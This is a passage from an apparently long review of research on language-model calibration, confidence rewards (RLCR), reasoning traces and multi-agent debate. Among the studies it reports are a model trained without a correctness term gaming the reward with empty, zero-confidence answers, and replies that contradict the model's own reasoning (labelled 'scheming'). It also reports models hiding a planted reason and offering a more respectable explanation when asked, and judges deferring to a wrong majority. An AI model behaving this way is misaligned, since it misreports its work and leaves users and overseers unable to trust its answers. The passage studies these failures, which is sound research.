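The model's stated confidence affects only the last term, which is zero when q equals p. When p is 0.6, stating a confidence of 0.6 gives an expected reward of 0.36, while stating 1.0 gives 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20. Stating 0.2, which is too low by the same amount, also gives 0.20.

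The reward also favors the answer most likely to be correct. When the model reports its confidence accurately, the expected reward is p², which is 0.36 for 1931 at 0.6 but only 0.09 for 1932 at 0.3.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. Without the correctness term, a model that reports 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time has an expected reward of −0.24, while a model that deliberately answers wrongly and reports zero confidence gets 0. When Damani and colleagues trained a model without that term, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero.

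The choice of penalty also matters. With a logarithmic penalty instead of the squared one, a model that accurately reports 60% confidence scores about −0.07 on average, so a nonsense answer with zero confidence again scores higher. On an artificial guessing task, a model trained with the logarithmic penalty gave an invalid answer nearly every time, while one trained with the squared penalty was right 34.4% of the time. On real questions, the model trained with the logarithmic penalty didn't collapse into invalid answers and did only slightly worse than the one trained with the squared penalty.

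### What the calibration reward achieved

Damani and colleagues mainly trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had no instruction training. They used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require the model to combine facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions lacked one of the two necessary paragraphs and another third lacked both, so the model had to learn to recognise when it didn't have enough evidence. It wrote 32 replies to each question during training.

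The table compares RLCR with ordinary training, which rewards only correctness. It also includes a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge the ordinary model's answers. The figures for new tasks are averages over six other datasets, covering trivia, obscure facts, maths, science and common sense.

| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | New tasks: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
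|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward and second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point and nearly eliminated calibration error. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. When the RLCR model skipped the written analysis, its calibration error rose only to 0.09, and its replies were less than half as long. Asking the ordinary model to write the same analysis lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

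Damani and colleagues also tested a reward closer to the threshold idea, with 1 point for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for an error. The model trained with it had a calibration error of 0.31. This reward only trains the model to distinguish confidence above 0.5 from confidence below it, and provides little training signal for finer differences.

Discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, improved much less than calibration. At RLCR's accuracy of 62.1%, a model that always stated 0.62 would have a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of about 0.24. RLCR's Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.37 for the ordinary model. Most of the gain therefore came from no longer overstating confidence, and a smaller part from better discrimination. The ordinary model's average token probability for its answer, which users don't see, was badly calibrated but ranked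 the answers slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did (AUROC 0.72).

### Transfer to new tasks

The trained model's average calibration error on new tasks was 0.21, about half the ordinary model's but still high, and results differed between datasets. On one test of common sense, all the methods answered about 90% of the questions correctly. The ordinary model states 85% to 100% confidence on everything, so it looked well calibrated there by coincidence.

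Training on 15,000 maths problems gave a similar result. On maths, RLCR lowered the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no loss of accuracy (72.7% compared with 72.9%). On other subjects, its calibration error was 0.25, compared with 0.49 for the ordinary model.

In another version, Damani and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 500 examples with better written analyses. Calibration improved further, but accuracy on other subjects fell to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR. The model often worked out the right answer and then entered an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding one line to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

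They also checked whether the confidences in conflicting answers were consistent. If only one answer can be right, the confidences in the different answers should add up to no more than 1, as 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 do for the bridge. On HotpotQA, the RLCR model's totals were close to 1. On new tasks they often exceeded 1, though by less than the ordinary model's. A user who happened to receive 1932 might therefore still see a high confidence beside it.

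*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) extends the reward to replies that list several answers. The model states a confidence for each answer, and the penalty is the average squared error over the list. When only one answer can be right, training also rewards the model for keeping the sum of its confidences at or below 1. In the bridge example, a well-trained model could show the disagreement by listing all three years with their confidences in one reply.

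### Later attempts with similar rewards

The method's results depend on the model. Damani and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA training with two other models. OLMo-2-7B's calibration error was 0.09, compared with 0.38 after ordinary training, and Qwen3-8B's was 0.23, compared with 0.36. Qwen3-8B's Brier score was 0.28, which is worse than if it had always stated its average accuracy, though its calibration on new tasks clearly improved.

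*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a failed attempt with a similar reward on Qwen3-14B. Over 437 training steps, the model's average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93, while its accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The runs had little tuning, so they show only that calibration didn't emerge easily in that setting. Fine-tuning the same starting model without reinforcement learning reduced the calibration error to 0.031.

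*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Before reinforcement learning, nearly all of a model's stated confidences may fall within a narrow range. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that the model sometimes produces, so a model that almost never outputs 0.3 rarely gets the higher reward that 0.3 would earn on a difficult question. In the paper's experiments, training Qwen3-8B with RLCR lowered its calibration error, but its confidences stayed bunched together, much like those of model A in the first section's example.

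*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that RLCR's confidences on maths problems were bunched at the high end. RLCR had a lower calibration error than the paper's own method on the kind of problem used in training, but not on new tasks.

Training can also make a model underconfident. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), some runs with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model got stuck at a confidence of about 0.1 for hundreds of steps, even as accuracy improved. The problem mostly disappeared in repeat runs, so a single success or failure is weak evidence of how well a reward works.

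Researchers disagree about whether to train accuracy and calibration together. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that in an overconfident model, the changes that most improve accuracy tend to worsen calibration, and proposes separate training signals for the two. Damani and colleagues suggest that the two goals may help each other. In their tests, training an already accurate model on the analysis and confidence alone left a calibration error of 0.08, compared with 0.03 for joint training. Their proof describes the best possible behaviour but not how training reaches it, so it doesn't settle the dispute.

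### Fine-tuning on the model's own disagreement

RLCR needs questions with known answers. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, avoid this by training a model to match its hedges to the spread of its own samples:

1. Sample ten answers to each question.
2. For each answer, compute the share of the other nine that don't contradict it.
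3. Convert that share into a hedge, using a table based on how people interpret such words.
4. Add the hedge to the answer, either within the sentence or as a separate sentence at the end.
5. Fine-tune the model on all ten hedged answers.

The bridge would produce these training examples:

| Answer | Copies | Other samples that agree | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 | 6 | 5 of 9 (0.56) | Likely |
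| 1932 | 3 | 2 of 9 (0.22) | Unlikely |
| 1937 | 1 | 0 of 9 (0) | Impossible |

Because all ten answers stay in the training data, the model should still give each year about as often as before. But it learns to word the answers differently, so a user who receives 1932 would also see that the model has little confidence in it.

Eikema and colleagues used 5,654 questions from PopQA and tested three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Training with hedges placed within the sentence raised the faithfulness score (cMFG) of the largest model, OLMo2 13B, from 0.52 to 0.78. The original model scored only 0.58 when asked to hedge. The trained model scored 0.76 and 0.77 on two other sets of factual questions, and its accuracy fell by at most 3.3 points.

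These scores are only slightly above the 0.75 that a model could get by wording every answer as an even bet, and the weakest of the three models scored 0.71. But the trained OLMo2 model varied its wording, from "impossible" to "certain". Its largest drops in faithfulness from the original model were mostly on questions where its samples agreed, because it hedged answers it should have given plainly.

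The trained model's choice of hedges can also mislead readers. On PopQA, 34% of its answers used "impossible" and another 20% used "almost impossible". Asked who directed a film, the model answered in one sample that it was "almost impossible" that Roger Michell had. The low rating correctly reflects how seldom the model would repeat the name. But a reader would take the sentence as evidence against Michell, when the model is only uncertain who the director was. "I don't know, but one guess is Roger Michell" would be clearer.

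The two training methods also treat repeated errors differently. If a model names Keir Starmer as prime minister in all ten samples, this fine-tuning teaches it to call the answer certain. RLCR would penalise that confidence if the training questions had up-to-date answers. Eikema and colleagues accept this limitation and leave correctness to other parts of training.

### When training labels go out of date

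A hedge that was right when researchers prepared the training data may become wrong as training changes the model. Suppose the data says "likely 1931" because six of ten samples gave that year. If the model later gives 1931 every time, the example teaches it to express too little confidence. If it gives 1931 less often than before, the same example teaches it to express too much. Yona and colleagues call this a bootstrapping paradox. Models rarely learn to hedge from ordinary text, so they need examples, but the correct hedge depends on how consistently the model gives an answer at that moment.

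Fine-tuning on hedges could change the model's answers and so make the labels inaccurate. Eikema and colleagues compared the distributions of answers before and after this training and found little change, so most labels probably remained valid through it. Later training on new facts or skills is a greater risk. Developers could sample the model again and replace the labels after each major stage. For these small models, preparing the data took 15 hours and fine-tuning took about 2.5 hours.

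Reinforcement learning avoids fixed labels during training because it scores each stated confidence against an answer the current model has just produced. Damani and colleagues suggest that adapting to a changing model may help RLCR work on new tasks, though they did not test this separately. After training stops, what the model learned about its confidence can also go out of date.

### Does post-training damage calibration?

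*Post-training* is everything developers do after a model has learned to predict text, including instruction training and reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues explain why a model may be better calibrated before this stage. Training to predict text penalizes the model for giving too much or too little probability to what comes next, which pushes it toward accurate probabilities, whereas rewarding only correct answers does not.

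As evidence, Yona and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities the model gave to the options matched its accuracy well, but afterwards they matched it less well. Yona and colleagues also cite several studies that found the same pattern, and they want training methods that preserve the original signal.

The evidence is less clear for the confidence a model states in words or numbers. In the HotpotQA experiment, ordinary reinforcement learning raised calibration error on new tasks from 0.40 to 0.46. On HotpotQA itself, the error fell from 0.53 to 0.37, mainly because the model became much more accurate while remaining overconfident. With OLMo-2 and Qwen3, the error on new tasks hardly changed, although those models had already had some post-training. Damani and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models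 trained on human feedback stated confidence that was better calibrated than their token probabilities.

Post-training therefore seems to damage the probabilities more consistently than the stated confidence, which was often poor to begin with. To use the original probabilities, a developer would have to record them before post-training or find a way to preserve them.

### A separate report after the answer

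In 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write "confessions", separate reports that follow the answer. The answer can then stay short and fluent, and the user can learn from the report what was wrong with it.

According to Yona and colleagues, the models learned to confess to intentional safety violations, but this did not carry over to hallucinations. They argue that a model cannot report an error it has no internal means of recognising. This explanation is convincing for errors that appear in every sample, but less so for a question like the one about the bridge, where a report based on several samples could mention the other years.

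## Competing viewpoints within one reasoning trace

A reasoning model often writes down its doubts as it reasons, without producing a separate report of them. If a user asks when the bridge opened, the model might write "It opened in 1931. Wait, traffic may only have started in 1932" in its trace and then reply only "1931".

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that reasoning models solve hard problems better than other models partly because their traces simulate a discussion between viewpoints with different personalities and expertise. They call this a *society of thought*. If they are right, many traces contain disagreements that a system could show the user.

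### Counting conflicts in traces

Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems in logic, maths, science and instruction following to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. They gave the same problems to four instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained to follow requests but not to reason at length. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then counted four behaviours in each trace:

- *Question and answer*: the trace poses a question and later answers it.
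- *Perspective shift*: it moves to a different idea, assumption or approach.
- *Conflict of perspectives*: it disagrees with or corrects something, as in "Wait, that can't be right".
- *Reconciliation*: it combines conflicting views, as in "So perhaps both are true if...".

They compared each reasoning model with its closest instruction-tuned relative on the same problems, adjusting for trace length. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, in the share of traces where a behaviour occurred more than once.

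| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1 compared with DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B compared with Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | +34.5 | +45.9 |
| Perspective shift | +21.3 | +37.8 |
| Conflict of perspectives | No estimate in the text | +29.3 |
| Reconciliation | +19.1 | +34.4 |

While working on a chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1 interrupted its reasoning with the objection that a compound was "cyclohexa-1,3-diene, not benzene". DeepSeek-V3 did not correct itself on the same problem and got it wrong. DeepSeek-R1 challenged and corrected its own reasoning more often on harder problems and very rarely on simple logic problems.

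The counts seem fairly dependable. The judge's counts of conflicts agreed well with a human rater's (0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement), though agreement was only 0.63 for questions and answers. The adjustment for length is less certain because it requires an assumption about how these behaviours increase as a trace gets longer.

### Steering and training experiments

Kim and colleagues tested whether the exchanges improve accuracy by steering a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into simpler directions called features. From 32,768 features, they picked one that responds to expressions of surprise or realisation, such as "Oh!", and added it to the activations at every token.

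The model was solving Countdown puzzles, which involve combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Steering towards the feature raised accuracy on 1,024 puzzles from 27.1% to 54.8% and made all four behaviours more frequent. Steering away from it made all four less frequent but lowered accuracy only to 23.8%.

Most of the doubling seems specific to the feature Kim and colleagues selected, rather than to conversation in general. When they steered with randomly chosen features, those linked to conversation beat the others by only 4.2 percentage points. "Oh!" may prompt another attempt, which helps in a puzzle where the model can check each equation. Their analysis gives this explanation limited support, since it attributes only the smaller part of the effect to behaviours such as checking and backtracking.

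A second experiment used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B on the same kind of puzzle. The reward depended mostly on whether the answer was correct and slightly on the format. Over 250 steps, accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%, and self-questioning and conflict in the traces increased, although the reward didn't depend on either. Reconciliation hardly increased. The model learned to drop failed approaches rather than combine them, which makes sense in a puzzle because a wrong equation has no further use. On a contested question, however, the user may need to see the view the model dropped.

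Kim and colleagues also compared two ways of preparing a model for this training. They fine-tuned one copy on solutions written as a dialogue between two to four characters, and another on solutions to the same puzzles written in a single voice.

| Model | Training step | Accuracy after dialogues | Accuracy after monologues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40 | 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70 | 11% | 5% |
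| Llama-3.2-3B | 150 | 40% | 18% |

A Qwen model prepared with neither dialogues nor monologues eventually caught up with the one prepared with dialogues. The dialogues and monologues may also have differed in more than the number of voices. In the sample dialogue, the characters get 20 instead of 32 and start again, while the sample monologue goes straight to the right equation and checks it. If those samples are typical, the dialogues also taught the model how to recover from a mistake. Monologues with as many false starts would have been a fairer comparison.

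### Are the viewpoints in the trace or in the labels?

The evidence for separate viewpoints comes mostly from the judge model. Kim and colleagues had the model count the perspectives in each trace, fill in a personality questionnaire for each one, and assign every part of the text to one of them. In a trace about rewriting a single sentence, the judge model identified seven perspectives. One was a "semantic fidelity checker", which objected that a proposed wording added an idea that wasn't in the original.

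Kim and colleagues checked the judge on 1,196 transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated strongly with the true numbers (0.86). It assigned 82% of the text to the right speaker in two-speaker debates and 69% in four-speaker debates.

But every transcript had at least two speakers. The test shows that the judge can tell real speakers apart, but it doesn't show whether the judge would mistake one speaker for several. A recording of one person solving a problem aloud would test this, since people also say "wait, that can't be right" when they work alone.

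The study's evidence from activations has a similar weakness. Kim and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's traces activated a wider range of features related to personality and expertise. However, their classifier put 64% of all features in one of those two groups, and it counted programming terminology as expertise. A trace could appear to contain many experts simply because it covers many topics.

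In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning helps models predict where people disagree about hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot replies. They asked models what share of human annotators would choose each label, and told them to consider possible disagreement. On the items that divided people most, reasoning models beat comparable ordinary models in only 18% of comparisons. However, asking the ordinary models to reason step by step usually improved their predictions. The results give little support to the idea that more internal debate represents human disagreement better, though a trace could still contain several viewpoints that the final estimate leaves out.

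The sounder finding is that reasoning models question and correct themselves much more often. Describing those corrections as a society is an interpretation, and Kim and colleagues leave open whether a trace resembles a group discussion or one mind imagining one.

It matters more to the user whether a conflict is still unresolved when the trace ends. If a model's equation gives 20 instead of 32, no doubt remains once the model finds one that works. But if the model is unsure whether the bridge opened in 1932, the trace may end without an answer. Both cases are labeled as conflicts, but the reply should mention only the second.

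### Doubts that do not reach the reply

The trace and the reply can contradict each other. In *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a test for inconsistencies in open reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. In one example, the model works out in its trace that the answer is 70, then gives 777 in its reply. In another, the model says in its trace that it is guessing, then presents a reasoned case for the same option in its reply. In other cases, the reply follows a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that everyone else chose A, without mentioning the hint.

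Yang and colleagues found such mismatches in all the models they tested. Telling a model to skip its reasoning or keep it short, as developers do to save computation, made the mismatches more common. They call this behaviour "scheming", which seems too strong for some of their examples. Several of these come from a model with 0.6 billion parameters, which may simply have lost track of its own result.

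An explanation can also hide how easily the answer could have changed. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked eight models factual questions and showed them a document with a wrong answer. In one version, the document arrived after the model had answered. In another, the model was prompted to rely on its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. In 71 cases, the same model accepted the wrong answer in one version and rejected it in the other.

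The explanations for these opposite answers were almost as similar as the explanations for identical answers (0.78 compared with 0.82; explanations of unrelated questions scored 0.14). For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice described Tsutomu Seki as an astronomer who had discovered a comet and taught guitar. It then allowed in one reply that another Seki might be a politician, as the document claimed, but rejected the claim in the other. It rated its confidence 4 out of 5 both times.

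This similarity score is limited because two texts about the same person will resemble each other even if they argue for different conclusions. The main analysis also left out replies that gave neither answer clearly, including hedges, replies with several answers, and new errors. For obscure facts, these made up between 22% and 51% of a model's replies. The study is therefore better evidence about models that chose a side than about how often models disclose a conflict.

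In the three models that produce a separate reasoning text, the reasoning differed more between opposite answers than the explanations in the replies did. The difference came mainly from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the samples were small. Jeripity Venkata also cites work by Yüksel and colleagues in which twelve reasoning models acknowledged a planted influence 87.5% of the time in their traces but 28.6% of the time in their replies. Both results suggest that traces contain relevant information that replies leave out.

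### When the answer changes during reasoning

A model can also be confident in one answer partway through a trace and then end with another. Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, extracted an answer from a point in the reasoning where the model was already confident and compared it with the final one. When the two differed, they asked Qwen3-8B to choose between them without saying which had come first.

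| | MuSR (reasoning about stories) | MMLU-Pro (academic questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the final answer | 97.7% | 95.1% |
| Chose correctly when only the final answer was right | 93.8% | 96.2% |
| Chose correctly when only the earlier answer was right | 0.0% | 6.7% |

The preference can do harm because the final answer is often worse than the earlier one. The figures imply that when exactly one of the two answers was right, it was the final one in about 63% of cases on MMLU-Pro and only 47% on MuSR. So on MuSR, further reasoning replaced a right answer slightly more often than it corrected a wrong one. Even when the model chose wrongly, it gave its choice a probability that rounded to 100%.

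More reasoning can also leave an early mistake in place. Shen and Yao had the model answer MuSR questions immediately and then again with full reasoning. Of the answers that were wrong at first, 62% stayed the same. A long trace may therefore contain many objections and still support the answer the model would have given without reasoning.

To address this, they consult three other models when the earlier and final answers differ, which happened on about 17% of questions. With Qwen3-4B, this raised accuracy on one set of questions from 59% to 66%. The user still receives a single answer and isn't told about the conflict. The same check could also trigger a sentence such as "I first concluded that it was 1932". That would be informative if the model had changed its answer without good evidence, but distracting if it had only corrected its arithmetic.

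### Better confidence but worse abstention

If traces contain useful doubts, reasoning models should be able to report them when asked. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of questions. Each model gave an answer and chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models did better on every calibration measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons.

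On trivia questions, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had a calibration error of 0.04, compared with 0.13 for the ordinary version, though their accuracy was nearly the same. Most of the improvement came from less overconfidence, since the AUROC rose only from 0.77 to 0.78. The AUROC rose more between GLM-4 and its reasoning counterpart, GLM-Z1, from 0.68 to 0.78. Yoon and colleagues also compared Qwen3 with its reasoning mode on and off, which would be the cleanest test, but they list the same scores for that reasoning mode as for QwQ, so one set may be a copying error.

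The alternatives in the trace seem to improve the model's calibration. When Yoon and colleagues cut them out and left only the steps that supported the answer, the calibration error on trivia rose from 0.04 to 0.16. Removing the passage where the model assessed its own confidence raised the error only to 0.06. Ordinary models also became better calibrated when given three examples of reasoning that explored alternatives.

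*AbstentionBench* seems to show the opposite. In it, researchers at Meta compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that reasoning training reduced appropriate abstention by 24% on average. One of the reasoning models was also a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so a difference in model type probably doesn't explain the conflict.

The decline appeared even in maths and science, where the researchers had made ordinary problems unanswerable by removing the background information. The reasoning models often invented what was missing. A longer reasoning budget improved accuracy on answerable questions, but it did not improve abstention on unanswerable ones and sometimes made it worse.

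Both results can hold because the studies measured different things.

| | Yoon and colleagues | *AbstentionBench* |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | All had an accepted answer | Many had no definite answer |
| What the model had to do | Answer and state a confidence | Reply normally |
| What counted as success | Confidence that matched accuracy | A reply that did not answer definitively |

One of the benchmark's examples asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. A model that assumes the dog weighs 10 kg can reasonably be confident in its calculation of 50 mg, but the assumption could harm the dog. A model can therefore be good at judging whether its answers to complete questions are right and still fail to notice or mention that a question is incomplete.

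Yoon and colleagues also required their models to state their confidence. Some models rarely assessed their confidence even when told to, so the researchers inserted the start of a confidence assessment into the reasoning trace. In an ordinary chat, the model has no such prompt.

Better calibration also doesn't guarantee that a model will report low confidence. The Qwen model in the trivia example rarely reported confidence below 55%. On a harder set of questions, it was right 49% of the time, with a calibration error of about 0.20. If that error was all overconfidence, its average stated confidence was about 69%. A system that abstained only when confidence fell below 50% would have answered nearly everything, and about half its answers would have been wrong.

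*AbstentionBench* offers direct evidence that doubts in reasoning traces are left out of replies. Its judge model found more expressions of uncertainty when it read the traces as well as the final answers, but the final answers were still definitive. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have some internal sense of whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. Like Kalai and colleagues, the Meta researchers suspect the rewards used in training. In one series of models they tested, abstention declined after reinforcement learning that rewarded verifiably correct answers. A calibration reward might help, but only if some of the training questions have no answer. The most direct test would be to elicit the same reasoning models' confidence on the benchmark's unanswerable questions and compare it with their ordinary replies.

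### What users see of the trace

Showing users the trace could be a simple way to disclose these doubts, but the full trace isn't always available. Anyone who runs an open model such as DeepSeek-R1 can read the whole trace, while access is more limited for closed models. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) excluded closed models from its experiments because their reasoning tokens were not public. Jeripity Venkata, however, received separate reasoning text from Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 through their developer interfaces. Both accounts could be correct if that text was a summary or an edited version of the reasoning, in which case it may have left out some of the original doubts.

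Even a complete trace is a poor guide to how uncertain the model is. It comes from a single sample, so it may never mention an answer that three traces in ten would reach. It can also express far too much doubt. When the *AbstentionBench* judge took the traces into account, it wrongly classified more replies to answerable questions as abstentions, especially replies from s1, whose designers had encouraged it to write "Wait" and criticise its own work. A reader who treated every "Wait" as a warning would distrust many correct answers.

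Yoon and colleagues' experiments also suggest that hedges in a trace are a weak guide to which answers are wrong. Removing phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" made the model more overconfident, with a calibration error of 0.11 on trivia. But its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than before, with the AUROC rising from 0.78 to 0.84.

Text in a reasoning trace can, however, change the answer. Hao and colleagues inserted an instruction into the traces of three open models to leave a particular item out of a list, such as Einstein from the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. Across 50 such requests, the share of lists that included the expected item fell from over 99% to between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and the reason given for leaving it out.

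The researchers then asked the models why they had left the item out. Some inserted reasons were mild, such as pseudoscientific groups misusing Einstein's name, and others were extreme, such as hatred of humans. The table shows how often the models admitted the inserted reason.

| Model | Mild reason | Extreme reason |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.2% | 1.0% |

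Otherwise, the models usually gave a different and more respectable explanation, such as wanting to include a variety of fields. The true rates may be somewhat higher, especially for DeepSeek-R1, because the count seems to include replies that did name the item. The experiment also used planted reasons, so it doesn't show how often models conceal doubts that arise naturally. Still, a user who asks "Were you unsure about that?" can't rely on the answer to match the trace.

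An assistant could keep the full trace available for inspection, but the reply itself should mention any remaining doubts. Instructions can already help with this. *AbstentionBench* found that a system prompt describing when not to answer raised abstention in both reasoning and ordinary models, without many more unnecessary refusals. In the bridge example, a developer could instruct the model to name any alternative its reasoning had not ruled out, as in "It opened in 1931, though I could not rule out 1932." Given Kirchhof and colleagues' results, the developer would need to check those sentences against repeated samples.

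## Panels of models that debate before they answer

A panel of models produces separate answers that a system can count, whereas a single model's trace may only resemble a discussion. Some systems let the models read one another's answers and revise their own before a vote. The models then often agree, even when the result is hardly more accurate than a vote on their original answers.

### How a debate works

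Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, described the procedure that later studies build on:

1. The panel's members, usually called agents, answer a question independently.
2. Each agent receives the other agents' answers and reasoning.
3. Each agent writes an updated answer, and the exchange may continue for further rounds.
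4. The system returns the answer that most agents end with.

In one example, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent counted 225 gems and another counted 595, which is correct. The first agent changed its answer to 560 after reading both solutions, and to 595 a round later.

Du and colleagues mostly used three copies of ChatGPT and two rounds of debate. On arithmetic problems, a single agent was right 67.0% of the time, a majority vote 69.0% and debate 81.8%. On grade-school maths the figures were 77%, 81% and 85%, with a margin of error of almost four points for the last two. Debate also raised accuracy on biographies of computer scientists from 66.0% to 73.8%, and on exam questions from 63.9% to 71.1%. These factual tests did not include a majority vote, so they don't show how much of the gain came from debating and how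 much from having several answers.

The biographies improved partly because agents left out facts on which they disagreed. This settles the disagreement silently, since the reader gets a more accurate text but doesn't learn that the agents gave different dates. Du and colleagues also found the agents rather "agreeable". Prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers.

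Researchers still disagree about whether debate improves accuracy. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts two theories. In Hu and colleagues' theory, agents treat each other's answers as evidence about the question, and debate can beat a majority vote. In Choi and colleagues' theory, agents move towards their neighbours' answers, and the expected share of correct answers stays the same. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that results depend on the number of rounds, the speaking order, and whether agents see each other's reasoning or only their conclusions.

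### Seven judges and 600 programs

A user may also want to know whether the panel disagreed. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, measured what happens to that information during a debate. Seven models from seven providers, including GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku and Kimi-K2.6, judged whether 600 solutions to programming problems were correct. Shu ran each problem's full set of tests to check the verdicts.

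The judges first voted without seeing each other's verdicts. In each of the next three rounds, every judge saw the other six verdicts and up to 400 characters of the reasoning behind each. Shu dropped a solution as soon as any judge's reply contained no readable verdict, which left 291 solutions with votes in every round.

| | Before debate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous votes | 39.5% | 95.2% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
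| Votes of four to three | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Verdicts changed since the previous round | – | 11.8% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Accuracy of the majority | 91.8% | 92.4% | 92.4% | 92.4% |

The debate corrected two wrong majority verdicts and did not overturn any correct ones. Before the debate, the majority was wrong on 24 solutions, 8 of them unanimously. After three rounds, it was wrong on 22, all unanimously. A system that reported only the final vote would therefore present all 22 errors as unanimous verdicts.

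Individual judges probably did become more accurate, because most dissenters joined a majority that was right. That would help a user who relied on one judge, but not one who relies on the vote, because the majority was right almost as often before the debate.

A smaller test on 141 maths problems gave a similar result. One round of debate raised unanimity from 73.8% to 97.2%, and the number of unanimous errors from one to seven. But debate doesn't always produce agreement. In *The Consistency Illusion* (2026), one round raised the share of questions without a majority answer from 0.4% to 15.2% on one dataset. Three agents can each give a different answer, leaving no majority, but Shu's seven judges chose between "correct" and "incorrect", so they always had one.

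### Why the judges came to agree

To test whether the judges had persuaded each other with good arguments, Shu repeated the first round with less information. The table covers the 280 solutions that had readable votes in every version.

| What each judge received before voting again | Unanimous votes afterwards | Share of the full increase |
|---|---|---|
| (First vote, for comparison) | 121 (43.2%) | – |
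| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 219 (78.2%) | 69.0% |
| Only a request to take a second careful look | 234 (83.6%) | 79.6% |
| The peers' real verdicts without reasons | 251 (89.6%) | 91.5% |
| The peers' real verdicts and reasons | 263 (93.9%) | 100% |

Adding the peers' reasons made only 12 more solutions unanimous, a gain of 4.3 percentage points (confidence interval 0.7 to 8.1). Persuasion may not explain even that gain, since the reasons also made the prompt longer. On the other hand, the 400-character limit may have cut off some good arguments.

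The effect of the second look is harder to explain. Perhaps the judges made scattered mistakes at first, and most of them reached the same verdict when they checked again. In that case, much of the new agreement came from rechecking rather than conformity.

The percentages also don't divide the increase into separate causes. A judge that would change its verdict after a second look might also change it after seeing its peers' verdicts, so the 79.6% shows how much agreement can arise without peers but doesn't measure their influence when they were present. Similarly, Shu found that 96.3% of changed verdicts moved towards the majority the judge had seen, but many might have moved that way anyway. At least one judge did defer to the vote. It had found a real bug, then dropped its objection because "the majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation".

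The experiment with random verdicts is weaker evidence of conformity than it seems. Shu reports that 89.5% of the changes followed the random majority. But each random verdict had an 82% chance of being "correct", to match the judges' first votes. When six such verdicts aren't tied, the majority is "correct" about 99% of the time, so a general drift towards "correct" would produce nearly the same figure. Random verdicts split evenly between the two labels would distinguish conformity from this drift.

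Judges also differed in how often they changed their verdicts. In the first round of real debate, GLM-5-Turbo changed 0.7% of its verdicts and Doubao-Seed-1.6 changed 26.1%.

### The contested solutions that dropped out

The 291 solutions are not a fair sample of the 600. In the first round alone, Shu lost 277 solutions to unreadable replies, and these were much more contested than the rest.

| | Kept after round 1 | Dropped in round 1 |
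|---|---|---|
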